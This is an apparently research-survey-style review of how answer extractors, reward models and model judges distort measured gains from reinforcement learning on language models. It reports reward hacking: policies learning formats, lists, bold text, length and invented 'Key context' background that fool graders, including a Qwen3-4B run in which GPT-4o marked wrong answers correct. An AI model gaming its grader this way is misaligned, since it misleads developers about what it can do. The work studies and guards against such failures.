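*TinyV* (2025) found that programs that compute rewards by checking mathematical answers often reject correct ones, mainly because the answer or the answer key contains ordinary words. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that such programs accepted fewer than 60% of correct answers on a dataset with less structured answers.

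Learning the required form can be useful in itself. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained their Greek Qwen model with verifiable rewards, the share of answers missing the line the prompt asked for fell from 24% to 2.5%, while random rewards produced no such change. The model had become better at following instructions, so its score could rise even if its reasoning stayed the same.

The answer form that a policy learns depends on the flaw in the extraction program. A policy learns to box its answers if the program accepts only boxed ones, and to list guesses if the program searches the response for the correct answer as a substring. Training can also make a policy's answers harder for other programs to extract. For example, if a policy used to end with "Answer: 12" and training on a box-only reward replaced that line with a box, it will lose points on any test that reads only "Answer:" lines.

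## How much of a reported gain or loss is only a change of answer format?

A policy that learns to box its answers will score higher on any test that checks for boxes, whether or not its answers improve. Lyu measured this effect in released models. On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, it accounted for most of the gain measured with extractors from public code.

### Two readings of the same outputs

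Lyu studied pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and a model that another group trained from it on mathematics, with a verifiable reward and no supervised fine-tuning in between. The main result rests on four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. Two pairs start from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one from Qwen2.5-7B, and one from Mistral-7B.

Every model answered 500 questions each from MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Each question had two prompts, one with a sentence asking for the final letter in an answer box and one without it.

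Lyu then scored the saved outputs with four extractors copied from public code, and again with one fixed extractor. The fixed extractor checks six places for a stated answer, starting with the answer box, and moves on to phrases such as "the answer is" only if no box contains a letter. If it finds nothing, it marks the answer wrong rather than dropping the question, because dropping hard questions could raise a model's score.

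Let $A_h(M)$ be the accuracy of model $M$ when extractor $h$ reads its outputs, and let $\omega$ be the fixed extractor. The same outputs then give two gains:

$$g_{\text{rep}}=A_h(\text{trained})-A_h(\text{base}),\qquad g_{\text{fix}}=A_\omega(\text{trained})-A_\omega(\text{base})$$

The format gain is the difference, $g_{\text{rep}}-g_{\text{fix}}$, and the format share is that difference divided by $g_{\text{rep}}$.

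Take Qwen2.5-7B and its trained version on ARC-Challenge, with the prompt that asks for a box. The size of the gain depends almost entirely on where the extractor looks:

| Where the extractor looks | Change in accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Answer boxes only | +30.6 points |
| Six places, boxes first (the fixed extractor) | +9.8 |
| Answer boxes first, then other phrases and option letters in the text | +1.0 |
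| A line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 |

For the extractor that reads only boxes, the format gain is 30.6 − 9.8 = 20.8 points, a format share of 68%.

The remaining 9.8-point gain is still an overestimate. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's 500 outputs but in only 7 of the trained model's. In 43 of those 56, the base model had chosen the right option, usually by writing it out in full on a separate line. Counting them raises the base model's score from 78.4% to 87.0% and removes nearly all of this gain, so 68% is probably an underestimate for this example.

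### How much was left on average

Lyu defines a comparison as one pair of models on one test, with one prompt and one extractor. In 46 comparisons, there was a clear gain under the comparison's own extractor, and the fixed extractor could find answers at similar rates in both models' outputs. The gain averaged 22.5 points with the comparison's own extractor and 4.0 points with the fixed extractor on the same outputs. The pooled share of the reported gain due to format was 82% (95% interval, 77% to 87%).

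Selecting comparisons with large reported gains could inflate that share, because a large format gain makes a large reported gain more likely, but the selection seems to matter little here. The format share was still 79% over all 100 comparisons in which the fixed extractor could read both models' answers, where the average reported gain was only 7.5 points. The lowest share under any of Lyu's alternative rules was 75%, from the rule that pools every comparison with a nonzero reported change.

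The cause is that the trained models put their answers in a box more often. Among outputs with a readable answer, 26.6% of those from the base models contained an answer box, compared with 58.3% of those from the trained models. (These percentages include two pairs from outside the main four.) When the base models didn't use a box, they usually stated the answer in words. Unfinished outputs can't explain the difference, because it was wider (34.7% compared with 81.9%) on questions where neither model reached the token limit.

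Asking for a boxed answer in the prompt lowered the format share only from 86% to 79%, because the trained models still followed the instruction more often than the base models did. The choice of extractor had a larger effect. The share was about 84% for the two extractors that read only boxes and 56% for the one that also reads letters in the text.

The fixed extractor was Lyu's own, so its rules might have produced the result. As a check, two language models each read 2,720 of the responses without seeing the answer key or which model had written them, and a third settled their disagreements. Their readings gave a format share of 77%. When the extractor had found a letter, they chose the same one 98.6% of the time. When it had found none, they often found an answer. They found the correct one in 52% of these responses from the trained models but only 39% of those from the base models, which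 explains why their format share was lower than the extractor's.

This is good evidence for "most of the gain", but not for a precise figure. The interval around 77% runs from 70% to 85%, which is too wide to show whether it differs from 82%. All three readers were Claude models, so they may share the same mistakes, and no person has checked the responses.

### Apparent losses

Changes of format can also lower a score. In the other 54 of the 100 comparisons, the extractors measured an average loss of 5.2 points, but the fixed extractor measured a loss of only 0.5 points on the same outputs. Many of the losses came from the extractor that looks for a line beginning "Answer:". It gave the trained model exactly 0% in 14 of the 25 comparisons it scored, because the model had put its answers in boxes. Neither prompt had asked for an "Answer:" line, so these scores partly reflect a mismatch that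 Lyu created by applying every extractor to every test.

A fixed extractor can go wrong in the same way. Lyu ran a small pilot with Llama-3.1-8B and its trained version on 50 questions from ARC-Challenge and 50 from MMLU. Neither model wrote readable boxes, even when asked, and training moved the answers out of the other places where the fixed extractor looks:

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
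| Outputs | 100 | 100 |
| Answers found | 80 | 53 |
| Answers found and correct | 59 | 40 |
| Conditional accuracy | 73.8% | 75.5% |
| Measured accuracy | 59% | 40% |

The score measured with the fixed extractor fell by 19 points, although the trained model was slightly more accurate on the answers the extractor could parse. If the extractor had parsed 80 of the trained model's answers and the same share of them had been correct, the score would have been about 60% instead of 40%.

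On the same 100 questions, one of the box-only extractors reported no change because it could not read either model's answers. The other reported a gain of 5 points because it returns the whole response when it finds no box, and Lyu's scoring then looks at the first character. A response that opens with the word "Answer" therefore counts as a choice of option A.

Lyu concludes that the pilot shows a collapse in extraction and not a loss of capability. The collapse in extraction is clear, but the data can't rule out a loss of capability. With 80 and 53 extracted answers, the 1.7-point difference in conditional accuracy has a standard error of nearly 8 points. The 47 answers that the extractor missed in the trained model's outputs could also differ in accuracy from those it found. Depending on how many of them were right, the trained model answered between 40 and 87 questions correctly. The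 main result excludes this pair because the extraction rates differed too much.

### Where there was almost no format gain

The format gain should disappear when both models already write their answers in the place the extractor checks, and it did on MATH-500 and GSM8K, two mathematics tests with free-form answers. On these tests, 96% to 97% of readable outputs contained a box, for base and trained models alike. The average gain on the Qwen pairs was 9.7 points with the box-only extractors and 9.6 with the fixed extractor.

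Other extractors understated the improvement on these tests. With one that takes the last number in the text, the measured gain was 7.3 points, compared with 9.9 with the fixed extractor, so format hid part of a real gain. The result does not hold for every mathematics test and training run. Lyu cites Chang and colleagues (2026), who found that most of the in-domain gain under a strict scorer in their own runs came from a narrowing gap between its scores and those of a lenient scorer.

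The other exception is a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, trained with a different recipe, DAPO. Its format share was 2%, with an interval from −19% to 20%. The average gain over nine comparisons was 10.4 points with the extractors and 10.2 with the fixed extractor. Before generating these outputs, Lyu had said that a format share below 40% would limit the main result to models of 7 billion parameters and below.

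When the prompt included an instruction to box the answer, the 32B base model did so in 99% of its outputs, compared with 42% for the base models in the main result. That left little formatting for training to correct. Without the instruction, even the trained model boxed only 15% of its answers.

Most of the evidence for this pair comes from the prompt without the request, where the extractors agree partly by luck. One of the box-only extractors read at most 3% of the base model's outputs and 12% to 19% of the trained model's. Those few boxed answers gave gains of 10 to 12 points, while the fixed extractor gave gains of 10 to 13 points from most of the outputs. The gains are similar even though the box-only extractor was no more accurate here than elsewhere. Because this one pair differs from the others in size, training recipe and laboratory, it is also impossible to tell which of these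 made the difference.

### Stating an answer at all

If training teaches a model to state a result where it used to end its response without one, the fixed extractor counts the improvement as a gain in answers, not in format.

In an early trial, Lyu tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MMLU with a third prompt, which asked for the box in a different place. The gain was 18.0 points with the box-only extractor and 12.4 with the fixed extractor, so the format share was only 31%. But the base model gave no readable answer in 45% of its outputs, compared with 24% for the trained model. When the fixed extractor found an answer, the two models were about equally accurate, at 55.8% and 56.7%, so almost all of the remaining 12.4 points came from the trained model giving a readable answer more often. With the two main prompts, the format shares for the same pair of models on MMLU were 88% and 86%.

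Whether answering more often is an improvement depends on the purpose of the test. A model that finishes its answers is more useful to users, but the points it gains by finishing them are not evidence of better knowledge or reasoning.

### Rewards for format alone

Earlier experiments approached the question from the training side, by rewarding format and ignoring correctness. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a reward of 1 whenever a program could find a final answer in the output, right or wrong. They compared it with a reward for correct answers, on the same 1,209 problems:

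| | MATH-500 | Average of six mathematics tests | MATH-500 outputs with a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.0% | 17.6% | 60% |
| Reward for format alone | 65.0% | 28.7% | 94% |
| Reward for correct answers | 73.6% | 35.9% | 100% |

The format reward recovered 29.0 of the 37.6 points gained on MATH-500 (77%) and 61% of the average gain. Wang and colleagues describe the other 8.6 points on MATH-500 as improvement beyond format correction.

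Wang and colleagues also used a model judge to look for the correct answer anywhere in the response. The base model scored 35.8% with the judge, almost the same as the 36.0% it scored with the extractor, so it had not been giving right answers outside the box. By Lyu's definition, the format gain here was close to zero, even though a reward for format produced most of the improvement.

When the grader found no answer, it was mostly because the output didn't contain one. Wang and colleagues found that up to 40% of the base model's outputs on MATH-500 ended in repetition, which can prevent the model from reaching a result. A reward for a readable final answer discourages such repetition, and some of the answers the model now finishes will be correct.

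Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, ran a similar experiment on the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Rewarding any response with a non-empty answer box raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 13.8 points, nearly half of the 29.1 points gained from rewarding correct answers. But a reward assigned at random, regardless of format or correctness, raised accuracy by 21.4 points. A gain from a format reward is therefore poor evidence that the model needed to learn the format.

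Part of the explanation is how this model solves problems. Before training, 65% of its answers included Python code. The model had no way to run the code, so it wrote out the output itself. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without it 28.0%. After 150 steps of training with the format reward for boxed answers, 93% of answers included code. When Shao and colleagues gave that reward only to answers without Python, the improvement disappeared. So the format reward had worked largely by making the model use code more often.

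These effects depend heavily on the base model. The format reward made one OLMo model worse, and the random and incorrect rewards that helped Qwen models usually failed on Llama and OLMo. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the random-reward result to clipping in GRPO, which they show can strengthen behaviors the model already has. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes the cause as unresolved. A rival explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen the test in pretraining. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.

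### Base models that score too low

A reported gain can also be too large because the developers scored the starting model too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) compared the base models' scores in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including the two above, with official figures and standardized evaluations. In most of the papers, the reported scores were well below those figures. They suspect that the answer format, the extraction of answers, the sampling temperature, the token limit, and the lack of worked examples in the prompt contributed.

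For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, Shao and colleagues started from 49.4%, while a standardized evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) gave 64.3%. The higher baseline would change their results as follows:

| Reward | Accuracy after training | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any answer box | 63.2% | +13.8 | −1.1 |
| Random | 70.8% | +21.4 | +6.5 |
| Correct answer | 78.5% | +29.1 | +14.2 |

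Graphcore's *Spurious Rewards*, a chip company's summary of the paper, likewise puts the adjusted gain from the format reward at about zero.

This calculation mixes two evaluations. When *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* was posted on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected in the comments that a better evaluation might raise the trained models' scores by the same 15 points. The essay's authors agreed that re-evaluating every model would be ideal, but said that, as far as they knew, the trained models had not been released. The reader concluded that the papers offered too little evidence for their claims, not that the claims were false.

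Lyu's data let us test the objection on a different benchmark. The table gives accuracy on MMLU for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and one of its trained versions, with the prompt that asks for a box. It also includes the figures that the trained model's developers published from their own evaluation:

| | Base model | Trained model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box-only extractor | 24.0% | 55.8% | +31.8 |
| Developers' published figures | 38.0% | 56.6% | +18.6 |
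| Fixed extractor | 53.6% | 57.4% | +3.8 |

In this case, better answer extraction raised the base model's score by 29.6 points and the trained model's by 1.6.

The published gain of 18.6 points is harder to interpret, because the developers used different questions, a different prompt and random sampling. They also based their evaluation on code that reads option letters in the text as well as in boxes. Under that code's MMLU rule, Lyu's outputs show a loss of about 12 points, so unread boxes are unlikely to explain the low published baseline. Lyu does not claim to have split any published gain into format and ability. The risk is widespread, though, since in a survey of 18 recent model releases, 13 of the 17 results on such tests came from answers extracted from generated text.

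Extraction is probably not the main reason for the low baseline on MATH-500 either. The fixed extractor and the box-only extractors nearly agreed on such problems, and the model judge used by Wang and colleagues found almost no unread answers from the smaller Qwen model. The prompt is a better candidate. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the official chat template, a standard wrapper that marks the user's message and the model's reply, substantially lowered the accuracy of Qwen base models on this test. Reinforcement learning brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B up to about the score it had reached without the template, so in that case training had mostly taught the model to handle the prompt format.

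### Would the same happen with a learned reward?

Lyu's method can be applied directly to models trained against learned rewards, because it needs only the saved outputs of two models and doesn't depend on how either was trained. The 82% figure can't be generalized to them, because it comes from one family of releases trained on verifiable rewards, and nearly all of the reported gain came from the three Qwen pairs.

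Unlike a verifiable reward that relies on an extractor, a reward model or model judge can score an answer wherever it appears. If it scores a closing explanation higher than a bare boxed result, training may move answers away from the places a benchmark checks. The format gain would then be negative, and a policy that had improved could appear to have got worse.

The frozen-critic experiment described earlier provides some evidence from a learned reward. In the run with the whole length correction, about a quarter of the gain in training accuracy by step 110 disappeared when the program counted only the last answer box. That is roughly seven answers out of 256. Both scoring methods relied on answer boxes, so the result is little evidence about answers stated in other forms. None of these studies measured the format gain on an outside benchmark after training against a reward model or a model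 judge.

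## What happens when the grader is another language model?

A model judge avoids most of the errors that answer extractors make, but judges and reward models tend to give higher scores to answers with headings, lists, bold text or extra length. A policy trained on those scores can learn to add these features without improving the answer.

### Higher scores for the same words

To isolate the effect of layout, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, collected answers with a given feature, such as bold text, and made a copy of each with only that feature removed. They measured how often each grader preferred the original across 200 pairs per feature. A grader that ignored layout would choose the original about half the time.

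| Grader | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (model judge) | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| FsfairX (reward model) | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| ArmoRM (reward model) | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |
| OffsetBias (reward model) | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% |

All four of these graders favored bold text, but emojis helped with GPT-4 Turbo and hurt with FsfairX. A policy that adopts the formatting one grader rewards can therefore lose points with another. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX fine-tuned to reduce several other biases, favored lists more strongly than FsfairX did.

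Some of this preference may be reasonable, because a list can make a series of steps easier to follow. People also share the preference to some extent. In votes from Chatbot Arena, 7.6% of winning answers contained bold text, compared with 4.5% of losing ones. With GPT-4 as the judge on AlpacaEval, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. The two datasets are only loosely comparable because their answers came from different sets of models, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's preferences are typically stronger than people's.

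Layout can even make up for a false statement. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) reports the scores FsfairX gave two answers about why leaves change color. A long answer with bold text and an invented "autumn hormone" scored higher than a short, correct one. The margin was only 0.016 points, a 50.4% chance of winning by the Bradley–Terry formula, so the layout raised the score about as much as the invented hormone lowered it.

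The same pattern appears on RM-Bench, a test that varies the style of good and bad answers. FsfairX chose the better answer 88.4% of the time when that answer was also the more polished one, but only 49.8% of the time when the worse answer was more polished. For a reward model with 70 billion parameters, the figures were 92.8% and 52.4%. On RewardBench, that larger model was almost equally accurate whether the better answer was longer or shorter (96.7% and 95.7%), so a reward model can pass a check for length bias and still depend heavily on style.

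### Planting a preference with a few hundred examples

Earlier experiments showed that reward models can learn to favor length from a slight bias toward longer answers in the preference data. Zhang and colleagues tested how little data it takes to teach a reward model to prefer formatted answers. They removed every pair containing bold text or lists from a preference dataset, then added a few pairs in which the formatted version of an answer was preferred to the plain version.

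| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Preference for bold | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The dataset had about 71,600 pairs before the formatted ones were removed, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. So few can be enough because the two answers in each added pair differ only in layout, so the reward model can lower its loss on them only by learning a layout preference. The filtered data also contained no formatted answers that lost, which probably made the preference easier to teach than in an ordinary dataset.

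To test whether policies would exploit these reward models, Zhang and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in a pair more probable relative to the rejected one. The Llama model wrote five answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best and worst. Training increased the use of both bold text and lists with every reward model they tried.

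That includes the reward model trained on the filtered data, whose scores showed no preference for or against lists in the paired test. As with length, this can happen if answers that score well for other reasons also tend to contain lists.

Policies that kept generating new answers during training exploited the planted preferences more. Policies trained with PPO, or with DPO repeated on fresh answers, used more bold text and lists than policies trained with a single round of DPO. Repeated DPO needed 20,000 training pairs to reach the level that a single round reached with 60,000.

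### A judge that marked wrong answers correct

Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, describes a policy that learned to answer in a style GPT-4o often marked correct even when the answer was wrong. Su found it by accident while comparing four reward mixtures on each of four base models, all trained with GRPO. In one of the 16 runs, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference. GPT-4o also graded the policy's answers to SimpleQA, another set of factual questions, which Su used to track progress but not for training.

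Little changed for about 400 steps. Then, within a few hundred steps, the share of SimpleQA answers judged correct rose from about 5% to about 95% on the training curve. The share for HotpotQA rose from about 30% to about 95% at the same time.

Su examined the final policy on a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions, and GPT-4o marked 31.3% of its answers correct. (Su doesn't explain why this is so far below the training curve, so the two figures shouldn't be treated as the same measurement.) Only 6.7% of the answers contained the reference answer or its significant words, and about 40 of the 47 answers marked correct contained neither. The untrained model's rate was 8.0%, so by this measure the policy had learned no new facts.

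When Su had GPT-4o grade the same answers five times, the result stayed between 32% and 34%. The error was consistent, so averaging repeated grades from the same judge would not have removed it.

The policy's answers had become longer and more structured. On HotpotQA, 59% contained headers and 55% contained a "Key context" section of invented background, compared with at most 22% and 13% in any other run. Because the invented background changed the content as well as the layout, Su tested layout separately by having GPT-4o add headings and bullets to each model's answers, without changing the answers themselves, and then grade them again. A second test used a newer OpenAI model for the reformatting.

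| Policy | Test | Original | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Trained on mixed rewards | SimpleQA | 4.7% | 16.7% | 22.0% |
| Trained on HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Trained on mixed rewards | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 36.7% | 39.3% |
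| Trained on HotpotQA only | HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

GPT-4o's reformatting raised the other policies' scores by roughly 7 to 12 points, which suggests that the judge scores structured answers higher in general. Su argues that the HotpotQA-only policy gained little because it had already learned the style the judge scores highest. The evidence for this is mixed, since the policy lost points in three of its four comparisons but gained 10 in the other, almost as much as the other policies did.

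The test also depends on the reformatting models not changing the content of the answers. Both models probably knew some of the correct answers and could have added them, which might explain why the newer model produced larger gains. Su doesn't report how many reformatted answers contained the reference, a simple count that would help to settle the question.

The other 15 runs looked normal, including the three in which other base models trained only on HotpotQA, so a policy does not always learn to exploit a weakness in its judge. Su later replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line one that tells the judge to check only whether the predicted answer means the same as the reference, and has not seen the problem since. However, if the chance of a failure were still one in 16, another 16 runs would all look normal about 36% of the time. The new judge also grades both training and test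 answers, so its scores alone would not reveal a new weakness. Holding out the SimpleQA questions gave little protection in the original run because Su used the same judge for training and testing there too.

### Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Because its judge favored long answers, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what each win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's decisions:

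$$P(\text{win on }x)=\sigma\!\left(\theta+\phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\right)+\psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in length. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how much length affects the decision. Because tanh levels off, extra length has less effect as the difference grows. The last term accounts for instructions that are harder or easier for the baseline. The length-controlled win rate is calculated by setting the length term to zero and averaging the predictions over all instructions.

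Suppose $\theta=-0.4$, $\phi=1$ and the instruction term is zero. If a prompt changes the model's length but nothing else about its answers, the judge's win rate changes a great deal and the corrected one stays the same:

| Length compared with the baseline | Length term | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer by $s$ | +0.76 | 59% | 40% |
| Equal | 0 | 40% | 40% |
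| Shorter by $s$ | −0.76 | 24% | 40% |

The regression has to estimate $\theta$ and $\phi$ from the same decisions. It can separate them only because the difference in length between the model's answers and the baseline's varies from one instruction to the next. If that difference were constant, either one could account for the model's wins.

When Dubois and colleagues asked a GPT-4 model to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, controlling for length also raised the win rate's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for that improvement was borderline (p = 0.07).

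A correction for length can itself be exploited. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and similar in length. The regression then attributed the losses to length, and the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of $\phi$ reduced this to 12.2%.

Shinoda and colleagues still reported both raw and length-controlled win rates in 2026, and the two can rank policies differently. Adding a length penalty to one reward model's scores raised the resulting policy's length-controlled win rate from 37.5% to 44.5% but lowered its raw win rate from 47.5% to 40.2%.

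*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) objects that many requests have no right length unless the user gives one. It instead puts a word limit in each prompt and counts any answer over the limit as a loss. This rule removes any advantage from writing past the limit, but the score then depends on both the quality of an answer and the model's ability to count words. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit almost half the time.

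### What a short answer loses

When Dubois and colleagues asked the GPT-4 model to be concise, its raw win rate fell by 27.1 points and its length-controlled win rate fell by 8.1. The regression doesn't establish that the 19-point difference is judge bias and the other 8.1 points are missing content. Shorter answers often leave out something useful, and when they do, the length term absorbs the effect of the missing content along with any bias. The penalty on $\phi$ causes the opposite error by assigning some of the effect of length to the model.

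A rubric makes the two losses easier to separate, because it lists what an answer should contain. Suppose a rubric for "What is 15% of 80?" gives 5 points for the result, 2 for the method and 1 for a check. The answer "12" earns 5 out of 8 even from a judge that makes no mistakes, because it omits the method and the check. Whether the rubric should give points for those depends on whether the user needed them. Judge bias would cause a further loss if, for example, two answers both explained the method but the judge gave credit only to the one with a "Method" heading.

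Developers can measure judge bias by changing the form of an answer while keeping its content, as in the paired test by Zhang and colleagues. They can measure missing content by checking each criterion with a more reliable grader.

### Length adjustments in health benchmarks

HealthBench grades answers to medical questions against rubrics written by physicians. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that such rubrics can reward length, and that developers could use this to raise scores without making a model more useful. It therefore reports scores with a fixed adjustment for length:

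$$s_{\text{adj}}=s-c\,(\ell-2000)$$

Here $\ell$ is the length of the final answer in characters. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score. Longer answers lose points and shorter ones gain them, at a rate per 500 characters of 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional (a version for clinicians), 2.99 on the main HealthBench, and 3.92 on its hardest subset, HealthBench Hard.

The adjustment is large enough to change rankings. On the main HealthBench, GPT-5.5 has the highest raw score of these three models and the lowest adjusted one:

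| Model | Average length in characters | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

Other developers have adopted the same formula. On HealthBench Hard, the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives its own model an adjusted score of 25.3, compared with 41.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its own model's answers averaged about 4,100 characters, and GPT-5.6 Sol's about 1,700. Undoing the adjustment gives raw scores of roughly 41.7 and 38.9, so the adjustment turns KMed-31B's lead of about 3 points into a deficit of about 16.

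A fixed rate is easy to check and applies equally to every model, but it penalizes a useful warning as much as padding of the same length. It can also over-reward very short answers. Applied literally, the formula would give an empty answer 15.7 points on HealthBench Hard, where GPT-6 Astra's adjusted score is 36.6.

### What judges from other model families reveal

A policy can exploit a judge's mistakes in applying a rubric or gaps in the rubric itself. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at Scale AI used a panel of judges to tell these apart. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B checking its answers against the rubrics. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which were not used in training, then graded the answers with the same rubrics.

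Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met, and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Rejected by panel, medical | Rejected by panel, science | Growth in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% | 4.1× medical, 2.4× science |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend | 2.8× medical, 1.6× science |

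The training judges often gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion or merely mentioned the right topic. Longer answers contain more that such a judge can credit, which is consistent with length growing more under the weaker judge than under GPT-OSS-120B, even though the rubrics were the same. Judge error probably explains much of that difference, while the growth under GPT-OSS-120B is closer to what the rubrics themselves reward. The researchers ran each setting only once, so this is a rough estimate of how much each factor contributed.

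To look for gaps in the rubrics, the researchers had the panel of three models compare medical answers from before and after training with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it didn't. The average answer had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. On a 1-to-7 scale, the panel's ratings rose from 4.56 to 5.63 for completeness, but fell from 4.85 to 4.00 for factual correctness and from 5.71 to 2.80 for conciseness.

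In the comparison without rubrics, the judges had instructions to rate conciseness and to score an answer with many items and several errors below a shorter, accurate one. This may account for some of the 78.4%. The drop in factual correctness is harder to explain this way, because the number of incorrect claims also rose during training. On HealthBench questions, where answers grew by a factor of only 1.7, the panel was more divided and preferred the starting model in about 57% of the cases with a clear winner.

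The same policy's raw HealthBench score rose from 21.2 to 30.8 during training, while its average answer grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. Adjusting for length at OpenAI's rate for the main HealthBench would give scores of about 20.8 and 22.2, removing most of the gain. This is only a rough estimate, because OpenAI did not design that rate for this model or this grader.

The panel is also imperfect. The researchers compared its members with medical and science experts using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for passes and for fails. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80, so when it disagrees with the panel, either could be wrong. GPT-4o-mini scored lower, with 76.3 on medical answers and 74.5 on science, so its disagreements with the panel are stronger evidence that it is wrong.

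Changes in the gap between two judges' scores during training are more informative than any single disagreement, because one judge may be stricter from the start. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades answers every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, and does not interpret the size of the gap. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in the training judge, so researchers can check whether the policy exploits them without needing a perfect outside judge.

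## How can a change of ability be told from a change of form?

A score can fall after training because the model has become worse at the task, or because the grader no longer scores its answers correctly. Developers can usually identify the cause without repeating the training. The tests below are ordered from least to most effort, and the first three need only saved outputs. The cut-off rate in the first row is the share of outputs that reach the token limit before they end.

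| Test | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Log length, extraction rate and cut-off rate at every checkpoint | When the form of the answers changed, and whether accuracy moved with it | Whether the unread answers were right |
| Re-read saved outputs with a second extractor | How far a score depends on where the program looks | Answers in a form that neither program recognizes |
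| Have readers extract the answers without knowing the model or the key | What the unread outputs contain | Answers the model would have given with more room |
| Ask again with a fixed answer format | Whether the model gives the right answer when told where to put it | Any effect of the new prompt on the reasoning |
| Raise the token limit | Whether unfinished answers were on course to succeed | Whether the model is still useful at the old limit |
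| Rewrite all answers in one common form and grade them again | How far a judge's score depends on layout | Content that the rewriter added or removed |

### What the logs can show

Logging takes almost no extra work, because the grading code already has the numbers. If accuracy and the extraction rate drop at the same checkpoint, the grader is the first thing to check. If accuracy drops while the extraction and cut-off rates hold steady, a real loss of ability is more likely, though a program can extract the wrong part of an answer without any change in its extraction rate.

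Lyu trusted a comparison only if the fixed extractor found an answer in at least half of each model's outputs and the two extraction rates were within 20 points of each other. This rule is loose because a 20-point gap in extraction can by itself move a score by up to 20 points. In the comparisons behind the main result, however, the rates averaged 87% for the base models and 88% for the trained ones. Lyu also recommends publishing the base model's extraction rate, which developers can measure before training.

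The cut-off rate depends on the token limit as well as the model. In the stable frozen-critic runs of *Unlocking the Critic*, about 27% of answers hit the 5,120-token training limit, but fewer than 2% hit the 12,288-token limit used for most of the validation. A log therefore needs to include the limit next to the rate.

### Reading the same outputs again

When two extractors process the same saved text, chance variation in the model's answers can't explain why their scores differ. Across 112 combinations of model pair, benchmark and prompt, Lyu found a median gap of 15 points between the largest and smallest gains that different extractors measured on identical outputs.

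The second extractor should search different places from the first, because two programs that read only answer boxes will produce matching results and miss the same answers.

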